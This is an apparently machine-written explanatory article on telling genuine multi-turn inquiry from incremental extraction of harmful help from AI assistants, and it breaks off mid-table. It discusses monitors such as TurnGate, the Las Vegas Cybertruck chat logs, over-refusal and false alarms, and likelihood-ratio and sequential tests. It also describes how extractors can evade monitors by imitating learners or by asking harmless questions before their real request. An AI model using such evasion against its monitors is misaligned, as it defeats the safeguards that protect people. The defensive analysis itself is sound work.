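# Telling legitimate iterative inquiry from incremental extraction in AI conversations

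## Why the same questions can come from a student or from someone extracting harmful help

Much of the usefulness of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude comes from follow-up questions. A student might ask about a step that the last explanation skipped, or a programmer might report that the suggested fix produced a new error. *Iterative inquiry* is learning, research or debugging through follow-up questions, each shaped by the last answer. *Incremental extraction* is the deliberate gathering of harmful help in pieces that each look acceptable alone. The companies that run these assistants want to help people doing the first and stop people doing the second, but both groups can send the same messages.

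A *turn* is one user message and the assistant's reply to it, and the *trajectory* is the sequence of turns so far. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on defending assistants against harmful requests that users spread over a conversation, uses "trajectory" in almost the same way. In that paper, each new user message creates a new trajectory, which contains everything up to and including that message. A *monitor* is a separate model or classifier that watches a conversation and can flag, steer or block it.

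### One conversation, told twice

The TurnGate paper, which presents a monitor for such conversations, illustrates the difficulty with three questions. A user asks how to build a standard login page for a website, then how to connect the page to a cryptocurrency wallet, the program that holds the secret key to a person's coins, and finally how to log the wallet credentials in a local database.

Suppose the user is a web developer whose client wants customers to sign in with their wallets. She starts with an ordinary login page because she has built several, then adds the wallet connection. Next she has to save whatever the site needs to recognise returning visitors, a step she knows from every login system she has worked on.

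Now suppose the user is building a phishing site, a fake page that tricks visitors into handing over the secret that controls their money. He needs an ordinary-looking login page, a wallet connection to make it convincing, and a place to collect what visitors enter. He asks the same questions in the same order, and probably in the same words, because those are the usual names for the parts.

The two stories are the same up to the second answer. Both users need the same code, so a good reply to one is a good reply to the other. An assistant that refused at this stage would turn away many developers and barely hinder the fraudster, because any web tutorial covers login pages.

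They diverge at the third question because in a genuine wallet login the site never receives a secret. As the developer guide *Authentication on Ethereum* explains, the site sends a one-off message, the visitor's wallet signs it internally with the private key, and the site checks the signature against the visitor's public address. Nobody types or stores a password. A developer who understands this has only a public address to save, while the fraudster wants the private key.

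"Credentials" in the third question could mean the public address or the private key, and a developer new to wallets who assumes they work like passwords would ask exactly what the fraudster asks. The question is therefore only grounds for suspicion. The two people differ more clearly in which answer they can use. If the reply explains that the site should save the public address and never ask for the key, the developer gets what she needs, while the fraudster gets only a legitimate login page. Working code that captures whatever secrets visitors enter would give the fraudster the part his site still lacks.

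In *One Turn Too Late*, the paper that introduced TurnGate, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out that the same run of questions can stay safe if the assistant offers only high-level guidance, but become harmful if its answer supplies details that someone could act on. Their monitor therefore looks for the closure turn, the first turn at which the answers together would be enough to carry out a harmful aim. In the login example, they place it at the third question. That seems right for the fraudster, but a flat refusal there would withhold the correction that the confused beginner most needs.

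The order of the questions does not help much in telling the two apart either. Shen and colleagues describe a user with a prohibited explosive in mind who asks about starting materials, then reaction conditions, then purification. A laboratory course follows roughly the same order. People who want to make something and people who want to understand how others make it have to learn the same steps in the same sequence.

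A filter that checks messages one at a time misses harm that arises only when the messages are combined, so models answer harmful requests far more often when users spread them over several turns.

### The Las Vegas case

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army soldier, parked a rented Tesla Cybertruck packed with fireworks, fuel and other explosive material outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before it exploded. No one else died, but the explosion injured seven people. Six days later, police announced that he had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. Sheriff Kevin McMahill called it "the first incident that I'm aware of on U.S. soil" in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a particular device (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025).

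*Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025), an Associated Press story published by Fortune, reports that the man asked about explosive targets, the speed of certain rounds of ammunition, and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. These questions sound fairly mundane. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) quotes the same three to illustrate how requests that look harmless in isolation can add up to harm.

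The longer list of Livelsberger's questions is less innocent. At the police briefing, Assistant Sheriff Dori Koren showed questions about the amount of explosives he would need, how fireworks compare with TNT, and whether a bullet would be fast enough to ignite the material, according to Scripps News' *Investigators*. The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, mentions more questions from the chat logs that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave to the police. He asked how much Tannerite (a brand of rifle target that explodes when a bullet hits it) he could legally buy, where to find supplies on his route from Colorado to Nevada, and which phones he could activate without giving personal information. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT was used to plan Cybertruck explosion outside Trump hotel* reports that he asked more than 17 questions within about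 an hour, all in simple English and without the usual tricks for getting around safeguards.

Most of the questions in that conversation are ones an ordinary person might ask. Plenty of travellers wonder about fireworks laws in the last week of December. A target shooter would want to know the legal limit on Tannerite and which gun sets it off, because the product is made to be shot. People who care about privacy ask about anonymous phones. But it is hard to think of one ordinary person who would ask all of this in an hour and also want to know how fireworks compare with TNT. Even at the time, someone reading the whole conversation had a reason to stop and ask what the questions were for, which almost no single message would have given them.

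That reader still could not have predicted the attack. Livelsberger asked the questions quoted in these reports five days before the explosion. He named no target in them and does not seem to have settled on the hotel by then. Scripps News reported that he had first planned to set off the bomb at a glass walkway at the Grand Canyon, that he was still writing in his log about committing to the Grand Canyon as late as 31 December, and that investigators did not know why he changed his mind.

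Looking into Livelsberger's background might have made his questions seem more legitimate. McMahill said that he had no criminal history and that neither the FBI nor the local police had been aware of him. A check of his profession would have shown that he was a decorated Special Forces soldier, for whom questions about explosives and ammunition would not be unusual. Ten months later, the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Report urges changes after Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas* (2025) reported that he had a documented history of mental health problems, but nothing suggests that OpenAI had any way of knowing this.

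McMahill doubted that anyone could have flagged the questions in advance. He was probably right about government agencies, but OpenAI had the logs the whole time. According to The Star, one of the company's investigators looked at them only after the police had identified the driver.

Experts disagreed about whether ChatGPT should have answered Livelsberger. For the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025), a reporter put his 22 questions to ChatGPT again. It gave in-depth answers to 21 and refused only the one about what ammunition would ensure that the explosives went off. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought the content was plainly something a model should "just shut down". Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University saw nothing in it that Livelsberger could not have found elsewhere, but said he would worry if a chatbot had supplied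 hard-to-get information about a biological weapon. OpenAI similarly said that the information was already public, and added that ChatGPT had warned against harmful or illegal activities.

Pierson and Maynard may both be right, since she was judging whether the safeguards worked and he was judging how much the answers contributed. The replay is consistent with ChatGPT judging each message mostly by its own wording in January 2025, because it refused only the most explicit of the 22 questions. But one reporter's session is weak evidence, and OpenAI has replaced the models behind ChatGPT several times since.

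### The two errors

An assistant or monitor that has to sort such conversations can go wrong by blocking a learner or by helping an extractor.

*Over-refusal* means declining or blocking a request that deserved an answer, such as a learner's question. A *false alarm* is a monitor's flag on a legitimate conversation. The two often occur together, but either can happen alone. A flag might only queue the conversation for a human reader, without the user noticing, and an assistant can refuse a request that no monitor has flagged.

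The opposite error is a miss. The extractor gets what he came for, and usually gets it politely and with well-commented code.

Shen and colleagues give a monitor separate penalties for blocking a harmless conversation and for letting a harmful one run past the point where the answers are enough to enable harm. The formula does not specify the relative size of the penalties, so whoever deploys the monitor has to choose it, and the sensible choice varies with the subject. Maynard's remark about biological weapons is in effect a claim that the penalty for missing a harmful conversation should be relatively larger when the answer contains something the user could not easily have found.

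With the same evidence, reducing one error increases the other. If the monitor has only the text of the three login questions, a stricter rule at the third will stop more fraudsters but also more confused beginners. Reducing both errors at once requires further evidence that differs between the two users, such as the content of the drafted answer or what the user says about the purpose.

The errors are also hard to compare fairly because they come to light in different ways. A student who is refused knows it immediately, but the company may see only an abandoned chat. A miss usually stays hidden until harm follows and someone looks into it, as OpenAI's investigator did after the explosion. A company that counts only the errors it learns about is therefore likely to undercount both kinds.

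### Where a decision can be made

The assistant can act earliest. It has more options than anything that acts later because it has the conversation so far and is writing the answer. It can answer in full or in general terms, ask what the user is trying to do, correct a misunderstanding, or refuse. In the login example, only the assistant can write the reply about public addresses.

TurnGate is a monitor that checks the assistant's draft answer before it is delivered. It takes in the earlier turns, the new question and the draft, then either passes the draft or replaces it with a refusal. In the version Shen and colleagues tested, a block also ends the conversation, a simplification they adopted as a proof of concept. With that design, a false alarm on the third question would deny the beginner an answer and end her session.

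The last place is a later review of the account, which can cover many conversations and involve people. Brown and colleagues argue for defences that record each user's requests under a stable account and block the user once enough evidence has built up. OpenAI set up something similar after Las Vegas. According to The Star, an automated system assesses ChatGPT activity and raises alerts in an internal channel called AutoInvestigator when a user's activity seems to be getting more frightening. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so a false alarm on one user in a million each week would give staff 800 alerts to read.

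In June 2025 the system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar, a Canadian user who had discussed gun violence with ChatGPT. The people who handled the alert had to guess how dangerous the user was. OpenAI considered going to the police, decided there was no imminent and credible plan to hurt others, and banned the account. In early 2026 Van Rootselaar killed eight people in British Columbia.

That guess is easy to call wrong in hindsight. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told the newspaper that the false positives include people writing fiction and researchers who invent credible-sounding threats to see how a chatbot handles them. OpenAI said it worried about reporting people over nothing, given how distressing a police interrogation can be. A chat log may contain none of the information that Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, said is needed to decide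 whether a threat is urgent: where the user lives, what they have posted on other platforms, and whether they appear to have the means to follow through.

Account review also depends on there being time between the help and the harm. Someone could have read Livelsberger's questions in the five days before he acted. The builder of the phishing site has his code as soon as the third answer arrives, and he would still have it if he were banned the following week.

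## How learners, researchers and programmers ask follow-up questions

A pattern of questions is only suspicious if ordinary users rarely produce it. Long before chatbots existed, researchers studied how people look for information, first in libraries and later in search engine logs. Much of what they saw resembles extraction. People start with vague requests and get more specific, collect what they need in pieces, and ask for the same thing again in different words.

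### From a vague topic to a focused question

Carol Kuhlthau based her model of searching on two decades of research, first with secondary school students and later with many kinds of library users. In *Information Search Process* (2005), she describes six stages. A person notices a gap in their knowledge (*initiation*), chooses a general topic (*selection*), reads around it (*exploration*), settles on a focused perspective (*formulation*), gathers information that bears on that perspective (*collection*), and finishes the search and explains what they have learned (*presentation*).

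Kuhlthau was surprised to find that people became much less certain after they had started searching, during the exploration stage, because the things they read did not fit together. A student at this stage might ask an assistant several scattered questions and then, once a focus forms, a run of pointed ones. In a transcript, this can look like someone who asked about related things before requesting what he wanted all along. Another student might explore the subject in a lecture and open the chat with a question from the collection stage, with no build-up. Kuhlthau studied complex projects with a clear beginning and end, so her stages may not fit someone who only wants to fix a printer.

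Marcia Bates argued in *The design of browsing and berrypicking techniques for the online search interface* (1989) that people's questions keep changing during a real search, because each new piece of information gives them new ideas. She also wrote that they pick up useful information at every stage instead of finding it all at the end. She called this *berrypicking*, after the way people gather huckleberries, which do not come in bunches. Her paper challenged the standard model of her field, in which a searcher has one fixed need, types one query and receives one set of results.

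Bates listed six techniques that berrypickers use, including following footnotes, looking for later works that cite a known one, and browsing the shelf around a book they have already found. In a survey she cites, 69% of social science faculty relied on footnotes to find the articles they used. The chat equivalent of following a footnote is to ask about a term from the last answer. Her evidence came mostly from academics and students, though she thought other people searched in much the same way.

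Berrypicking closely resembles incremental extraction, since both consist of collecting useful pieces one at a time. Berrypickers' goals shift as they learn, according to Bates, whereas someone extracting harmful help has presumably chosen their goal beforehand. This difference is hard to see from outside, because a requirement that first appears late in a conversation may be something the user has just learned to want or something they had in mind from the start and kept back. Tannenbaum (2026) points out in *The Prompt Is Not the Query* that the transcript alone cannot show which it is.

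Marchionini (2006), in *Exploratory Search*, divides searching into looking up, learning and investigating. A lookup returns a definite fact, such as a number or a name. Learning takes several rounds of reading, comparing and asking again. Investigating can take much longer because it includes analysis, planning and searching for gaps in existing knowledge. The three overlap, and Marchionini notes that people often do lookups while learning. For example, a chemistry student who wants to understand why a reaction needs heat may well stop to ask how much it needs. On this account, asking for an exact value is a normal part of trying to understand something, although Marchionini gives no figures for how often it happens.

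### Counting the moves in search logs

Search engines made it possible to count follow-up queries. In *Patterns of Query Reformulation During Web Searching*, Jansen, Booth and Spink (2009) analysed about 1.5 million queries typed on 6 May 2005 into Dogpile, a search engine that combined results from several others. Their program compared each query with the same user's previous one. If the two shared a word, it counted a longer new query as narrowing, a shorter one as broadening, and one of the same length as rewording.

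The log contained 558,292 follow-up queries on the same topic. About 26% of them narrowed the query, 23% reworded it and 17% broadened it. The rest were clicks on the search engine's suggestions (22%) or switches to another kind of content, such as images (12%). Narrowing was the most common move, but rewording and broadening together made up about 40% of follow-ups.

Users also reversed direction. After they narrowed a query by adding words, 38% of their next moves broadened it again and 32% reworded it. These percentages cover only changes from one kind of move to another, so they exclude cases where users added words several times in a row. The frequency of those cases would matter most for judging whether steady narrowing is unusual. Jansen and colleagues do cite an earlier study by Huang, Chien and Oyang, who noticed that queries were longer and more specific at the end of a session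 than at the beginning.

Changes of topic were even more common. The program started a new session whenever a new user arrived or a query shared no word with the one before. It counted 964,780 sessions from 534,507 users, so about 430,000 queries, or roughly 44% of all queries after a user's first, were changes of topic by someone who had already searched that day. Some of these came hours after the previous query. Others weren't really changes of topic. For example, a user who went from "reptiles" to "snake" was narrowing the search, but the program counted a new topic because the two queries had no word in common. When the researchers checked 1,000 queries by hand, they found about 5% in the wrong category.

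Word count is a crude measure of how specific a question is, and the average Dogpile query had fewer than three words. Nearly 72% of sessions ended after a single query. The log is good evidence that ordinary people narrow their queries, reword them and drift between topics, but the percentages will not apply to conversations in which users write whole paragraphs and the assistant keeps them in context.

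### What programmers need to know about a program

Programmers ask more exacting questions. In *Asking and Answering Questions during a Programming Change Task*, Sillito, Murphy and De Volder (2008) studied what programmers need to know about existing code to change it, and how they find it out. Sillito's thesis of the same title is based on two qualitative studies of programmers changing medium-sized to large programs.

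The result was a catalogue of 44 types of question in four categories. *Paper Reading* (jifengwu2k, 2022), a set of notes on the study, lists the four categories as finding a focus point, expanding a focus point, understanding a subgraph (a set of connected pieces of code), and asking about groups of subgraphs.

Suppose a programmer has to change how an online shop charges for postage. She first looks for the code that calculates the charge, which is her focus point. She expands it by asking which other parts of the program use that code and what data they pass to it. Then she needs to understand how the connected pieces behave together, for example what happens to an order when the weight is missing. Finally, she may have to ask how the change would affect the separate code that handles refunds.

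By the end she is looking at more code than when she started, but her questions about what it does are much more exact. She began with "Where does the program calculate postage?", which she could ask about almost any shop's software. Now she asks what happens when a particular function receives an empty weight. That question concerns one line in this program, and she cannot safely make her change without the answer. Sillito and colleagues sorted the questions by the kind and scope of information they call for, not by when people asked them, so not every programmer goes through the categories in that order.

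As with the login page, someone who wanted to cheat the shop would ask much the same questions, including what the code does when a weight is missing.

### How long real conversations are

Most conversations with chatbots are too short to show any of this. In *Developer-LLM Conversations*, Zhong, Zou and Adams (2025) studied 587,568 conversations in which ChatGPT had written code, taken from WildChat, a public collection of chats that people had through a free website between April 2023 and July 2025. The user asked once and left in 81% of these coding conversations, and only 3% reached ten turns. Students also had short conversations with assistants built for three computing courses. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) reports that 86% of 12,060 conversations ended within three rounds, including a fifth in which the student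 never asked anything.

Other groups of users had longer conversations. In the pilot of *MonitrLLM* (2026), a project that evaluates language models with their users, 61.5% of conversations had at least one follow-up, rising to 71% for academic research and 80% for coding and debugging. For *ThoughtTrace* (2026), Jin, Li and colleagues recruited 1,058 people to chat about tasks they chose and found a median of eight messages per conversation, or about four turns. Participants in *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026) averaged 3.1 to 3.6 prompts per conversation, and debugging was among the purposes associated with longer conversations.

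Coursework can produce very long conversations. For *AI in the Wild* (2026), Karidi, Amir and Roll collected 2,078 chat logs from 821 students at the Technion in Israel. The average was about ten turns in the mathematics courses and about 27 in a course on organisational behaviour, though it varied enormously between students. The longest session in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study of undergraduates' chat histories, had 141 turns. A length limit that flagged only the top few percent of WildChat's coding conversations would flag the average student of organisational behaviour.

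People often follow up because the last answer was wrong or missed the point. In the *MonitrLLM* pilot, participants said that 30% of conversations with follow-ups had failed, compared with 12% of those without. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 378 multi-turn coding conversations and found that the model had failed to follow at least one instruction in 76% of them. *From Prompts to Propositions* (2025) summarises earlier work on GitHub conversations, which found that unsolved problems took more prompts than solved ones. The models in Zhang and colleagues' study are now several generations old. Current models probably give users fewer reasons to try again, so these rates may be too high for 2026.

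### What people do in their follow-ups

Jin and colleagues found that 57.0% of the user messages in their collection extended or deepened the previous task, 12.5% were entirely new requests, and only 2.9% asked the assistant to retry something. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that in WildChat, by contrast, 40.4% of user messages were new requests and 31.3% asked for a retry, usually with some feedback on what had gone wrong.

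Much of that gap probably comes from the categories the studies used. The WildChat analysis had no category for extending a task, so a user who asked for a second, related translation counted as making a new request. The models also differed. Jin and colleagues' participants used models from 2026, which may have got more things right the first time. Either way, a claim that legitimate users "rarely" rephrase depends heavily on which study it draws on and how that study counted.

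Users also change direction in long conversations. In two thirds of the conversations that Zhang and colleagues studied, each turn built directly on the one before. But 61% of conversations with more than four turns had branched into separate lines of questioning with branches of their own. Zhong and colleagues labelled the reason for each follow-up in conversations about automating business tasks with AI, the topic with the highest average number of turns. Among runs of three follow-ups, the most common, at 16%, was three changes of use case, meaning that the user kept moving on to a different problem.

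Zhong and colleagues also labelled 383 messages that came just before ChatGPT corrected a syntax error, a mistake in the form of the code that stops it from running. In 23% of them the user pointed out the mistake and asked for a fix, in 16% the user added specific instructions, and in 11% the user asked for the complete corrected program instead of another partial fix. A programmer who has received several fragments of code and lost track of which one replaces which would naturally ask for the complete program, but the request might alarm someone watching for extraction because it asks the assistant to put all the pieces together.

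Students often follow up on the assistant's answers. About 30% of the student turns that Karidi and colleagues analysed referred back to something the AI had said, about half concerned the task or subject, and about 20% concerned the student's own work. Students in the mathematics courses seldom referred to their own work, so a user's own attempt at the problem is an unreliable mark of honest study. A language model assigned these labels, and the researchers did not measure its agreement with human readers.

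Some of this questioning seems to be associated with learning. In *Towards Just-in-Time Adaptive Feedback* (2026), students wrote essays on their strategy for solving a problem and added missing points one by one as a language model commented. The model judged 43% of the essays correct before the conversations and 72% after. In *The StudyChat Dataset*, McNichols, Ikram and Lan (2025) found that students on an AI course who asked for help with concepts and code tended to do better in assignments and exams. Better students may ask better questions, so this result does not prove that the questions helped.

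### Details that users stop repeating

A user may state a purpose or a limit at the start, such as "for a novel" or "only in outline", and never mention it again. This can easily look like someone abandoning a cover story. Nobody seems to have counted how often legitimate users do it, but Tannenbaum, who works at the company Aiso, measured something similar.

He searched the user messages in 8,133 conversations for nine kinds of detail, including budget, location, use case and required features. In 50.3% of the commercial conversations and 44.8% of those from PRISM, a public research collection, the user's final message left out at least one kind of detail mentioned earlier. The share rose to more than 70% in conversations with at least five user messages. About a fifth of follow-ups introduced a new kind of detail.

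People leave earlier limits out of follow-up questions because they assume that whoever they are talking to remembers them. Someone who asks for a laptop under $900 and later writes "which one is better?" has not raised the budget. But a user who asks for an outline "for a novel" and later wants a working recipe has contradicted the earlier limit, not just left it unsaid. Tannenbaum's method does not pick out such contradictions.

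Requests for exact values have received even less attention. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) covers a sample of 67 exchanges about buying things, in which users sent 47 follow-up messages. Some of these asked for prices or cancellation terms, but the paper does not count them separately, and cancellation deadlines have little in common with technical values such as reaction temperatures.

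### Five supposed warning signs

All of these figures describe ordinary use, some of which may not be legitimate. Nobody checked the intentions of the people in the WildChat logs. For example, 3.4% of the coding conversations that Zhong and colleagues sorted by topic were about binary patching, or altering a finished program directly. The users asked about changing code while it runs and injecting bytes into memory. Some were surely maintaining old software or studying malware, and others may have been writing malware. Karidi and colleagues' students are a safer sample because they handed in their logs for course credit, but few students would hand in a conversation that made them look bad.

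Reading the conversations more closely would not fully solve this. Jin and colleagues asked participants to write down privately why they sent each message, then used three leading models to infer those reasons from the conversation. The inferred reasons averaged 2.93 on a scale from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the participants' own, where 3 meant partial overlap.

The table below lists five features that people often take as signs of extraction, along with what these studies found about each. A common feature can still be evidence if extractors show it much more often than other users do, but none of the studies compared the two groups.

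| Feature | How common it is in ordinary use | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Growing specificity | Common. Jansen and colleagues found that 26% of follow-up searches on the same topic narrowed the query. In chats, Jin and colleagues found that 57% of user messages extended or deepened the previous task. | Extending a task does not always mean narrowing it. There is no count of how often chat users narrow their questions several times in a row. |
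| Rephrasing after a refusal | Unknown. Second attempts of any kind made up 3% of user messages for Jin and colleagues and 31% in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. | Neither figure is specific to refusals. How often legitimate users rephrase after one appears to be unmeasured. |
| Requests for exact values | Probably common. Marchionini describes lookups of numbers and facts as a normal part of learning, and shoppers in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* asked for prices. | There is no percentage for any field, and nothing at all on quantities, temperatures or settings in technical subjects. |
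| Changes of topic | Common. They made up roughly 44% of searches after a user's first in the log that Jansen and colleagues studied. New requests were 12.5% of user messages for Jin and colleagues and 40% in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. | The studies do not separate ordinary changes from moves between a harmless subject and a dangerous one. |
| Dropped caveats | Leaving out earlier details is common. Tannenbaum found it in the final message of 45% to 50% of conversations. | The figure covers all kinds of detail, not stated purposes or safety limits alone, and does not show whether users went on to contradict them. |

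## What a run of questions can prove about intent

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a feature of a conversation suggests extraction. It is how many times more likely the feature is to come from an extractor than from a legitimate user. If 60% of extractors and 40% of legitimate users ask for exact quantities, that request has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. A feature with a ratio of 1 isn't evidence either way, and one with a ratio below 1 counts in the user's favour.

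### Multiplying the odds

The chance that a user is an extractor also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all conversations that really are extraction. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the two:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of extraction before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are those after. Suppose, for illustration, that there is one extractor for every 10,000 legitimate users. A question with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises the odds from 1:10,000 to about 1:6,700. If every later question has the same ratio, the odds grow quickly.

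| Questions asked | Combined ratio | Odds of extraction | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 58 | 1 to 173 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 3,325 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| 30 | 191,751 | 19 to 1 | 95% |

The last row is a reason to doubt the method, because thirty questions is close to the average for the organisational behaviour students at the Technion, and no question in this example is more than mildly incriminating.

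Later questions in a run often add little evidence of intent, because they follow naturally from earlier ones. Anyone who has just learned to connect a login page to a wallet will probably ask next about signatures, sessions and databases, whether the site is legitimate or not. The likelihood ratio for each question should therefore compare how likely extractors and legitimate users are to ask it, given that both have already asked all the earlier ones. Once the topic is clear, that ratio is often close to 1. Suppose the odds of extraction start at 1 to 10,000. Twenty questions with a ratio of 1.5 each would raise them to about 1 to 3, but if only the first three have a ratio of 1.5 and the other seventeen have a ratio of 1.1, the odds rise to only about 1 to 590.

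Multiplying the likelihood ratios of individual questions sometimes understates the evidence. Most of Livelsberger's questions might have had a ratio near 1 individually, but the combination would have had a much higher one.

A monitor can avoid both mistakes by estimating a single likelihood ratio for the whole conversation so far. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) does this for a related problem, predicting when an AI agent's series of actions will end in a wrong result. Another model scores each action. Because the scores depend on one another, *E-valuator* trains a classifier for each step on all the scores up to that point. It then divides the classifier's odds by the odds in the training examples to get the likelihood ratio.

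The same method would work for conversations. If half the training examples were extraction and the classifier gave a new conversation an 80% chance of being extraction, the odds of extraction would be 4 to 1 and the likelihood ratio would be 4. With one extractor for every 10,000 legitimate users, the real odds would be 1 to 2,500, or a probability of 0.04%. Taking the 80% at face value would overestimate the risk by a factor of 2,000.

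Few studies have measured ratios for the course of a conversation, and it is easy to measure the wrong thing. *PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) generated 7,525 multi-turn attacks on four models and represented each conversation as a path through a space where similar messages are close together. It then trained classifiers to tell successful attacks from failed ones by the shape of the path. The classifiers scored 0.991 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the failed attacks all ran to the eight-turn limit, while the successful ones ended after 3.3 turns on average, so the classifiers were mostly detecting length.

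When Ozmen and Majumdar compared only the first six turns of longer conversations, the score fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. Their figures imply that a flag was about 1.4 to 1.7 times as likely for a successful attack as for a failed one. That is roughly the ratio in the table above, but it covers all six turns together rather than each question. Their comparison included no harmless users, so it cannot show how well the shape of a conversation separates extractors from learners.

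### Why a longer conversation may not help

If the developer and the fraudster are equally likely to send each message, every likelihood ratio is 1, so multiplying the ratios leaves the odds unchanged even after a hundred questions. A more capable monitor would do no better. Sadhuka and colleagues note the same limit for agents: if successful and failed runs produce scores with the same distribution, no test based on those scores can beat random guessing.

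The limit on what a transcript can prove about intent depends on how often each group sends those messages, so a transcript that either a fraudster or a developer could have written may still be evidence. If it appears in 1 in 100 fraudsters' conversations and 1 in 1,000 developers' conversations, it is 10 times as common among fraudsters. But a monitor with access only to the transcript cannot tell which of them wrote it, so it has to treat both the same way.

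This limit holds even if one also reads the assistant's answers. The assistant writes its reply from the messages without knowing the user's intent, so the same messages make a given reply equally likely whether the user is inquiring legitimately or extracting. The reply may show that the conversation has become dangerous, but it does not change the odds of extraction. Only what the user does next, or information from outside the conversation, can change them.

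### Deciding before the conversation ends

A monitor also has to decide when it has enough evidence to act. Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, developed a test for this problem during the Second World War, originally for quality control in factories. An inspector updates the likelihood ratio after checking each item from a batch, instead of checking a fixed number of items. The inspector rejects the batch if the ratio reaches an upper limit, accepts it if the ratio falls to a lower limit, and otherwise checks another item.

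The limits follow from the error rates the inspector is willing to accept. If α is the rate of false alarms and β is the rate of misses, they are approximately:

upper limit = (1 − β) / α

lower limit = β / (1 − α)

With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 10%, the upper limit is 900 and the lower limit is about 0.1. Seventeen independent questions with a ratio of 1.5 would reach the upper limit, and six equally reassuring ones, each with a ratio of 1/1.5, would reach the lower limit. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that, for independent observations of the same kind, no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

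Stopping at the lower limit is risky in a conversation. A factory inspector can stop checking a batch after accepting it, but if a monitor did the same, an extractor could ask six typical student questions and then make his real request unobserved. If the ratio stays at 1, the test never reaches either limit, however many questions the user asks.

Sadhuka and colleagues' test has only an upper limit, so it either raises an alarm or keeps running. If its ratios are exact, Ville's inequality guarantees that no more than 1 in 1,000 legitimate cases will reach a ratio of 1,000, however long they last. Even then, an alarm is far from proof of extraction. If the prior odds of extraction are 1 to 10,000, a conversation that has just reached a ratio of 1,000 is still ten times more likely to be legitimate than to be extraction.

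In practice the ratios are estimates, so Sadhuka and colleagues set the limit from labelled examples. Their procedure would need about 3,000 conversations known to be legitimate to establish with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is no higher than 0.1%. That many conversations are easy to collect but much harder to verify as legitimate.

More elaborate tests may add little. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues compared Sadhuka and colleagues' method with a monitor that raises an alarm when a safety score crosses a fixed threshold. The simpler monitor was competitive and usually raised alarms earlier. The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of monitor. The monitors caught nearly all the harmful single-turn outputs when they used a scorer trained for the material in question, but fewer than 80% on multi-turn conversations when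 they used a general-purpose safety classifier.

### Extractors who imitate learners

A likelihood ratio can also go out of date if extractors change their behaviour. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, modelled this as a game between a "jury", which publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a "contestant", who can then spend money or effort to alter what the jury sees. The contestant will do so if acceptance is worth more than the money or effort it takes.

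One of their examples is the number of books in a household, which predicts how well the children do at school. If a school used it to choose pupils, parents could fill an attic with cheap books that nobody reads. Sounding like a student is even easier. An extractor can mention an exam, ask why a step works, or make a deliberate mistake for the assistant to correct.

If 60% of learners and 30% of extractors ask why something works, the likelihood ratio of extractors to learners is 0.5, so asking the question halves the odds that a user is an extractor. Once extractors notice this, they can ask it as often as learners do, which raises the ratio to 1. A monitor that still used the old ratio would lower the odds for a well-informed extractor who asked why, but not for a learner who only wanted a number and didn't ask.

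Keeping the rule secret is not a reliable defence. As Hardt and colleagues point out, the rule may leak, and outsiders can often work it out from the decisions. An extractor who is refused can reword the request and see what happens.

Some signals are hard to change. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam from a Brazilian social network. A spammer can reword a message freely, but removing a link to malware defeats the purpose of sending it. Similarly, a fraudster who wants visitors' secrets needs code that captures them. So evidence about what users need from the answer is harder to fake than evidence about how they ask. It still fails to show intent when legitimate users need the same content.

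Signals that are easy to fake still have some use, because some extractors don't try to hide their intent. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) calls weighing gains against downsides the "rational" model of manipulation, but real people do not always follow it. Livelsberger, for example, did not disguise his questions.

### Most flags are wrong when extraction is rare

Computer security researchers faced the base-rate problem long before chatbots. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson introduced it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

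Axelsson then imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, including ten from each of two break-ins. He grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten. For two thirds of its alarms to be right, even a detector that caught every break-in could raise only about one false alarm per 100,000 events. At 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of all alarms would be right, and he expected the staff to ignore the alarms. Improving the detection rate hardly helped, because the false alarms dominated the result. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, concluded that the fallacy was still in effect two decades later and that people in the field still had no clear idea how low a "low" false-alarm rate has to be.

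The same calculation applies to conversation monitors. In Shen and colleagues' main test, TurnGate blocked 82.3% of harmful dialogues, either early or on time, and 16.6% of harmless ones. A block was about five times as likely in a harmful dialogue as in a harmless one. The table shows what would happen to 100,000 dialogues if these rates held.

| Share that is extraction | Extraction blocked | Harmless dialogues blocked | Blocks that are right |
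|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 41,150 | 8,300 | about 5 in 6 |
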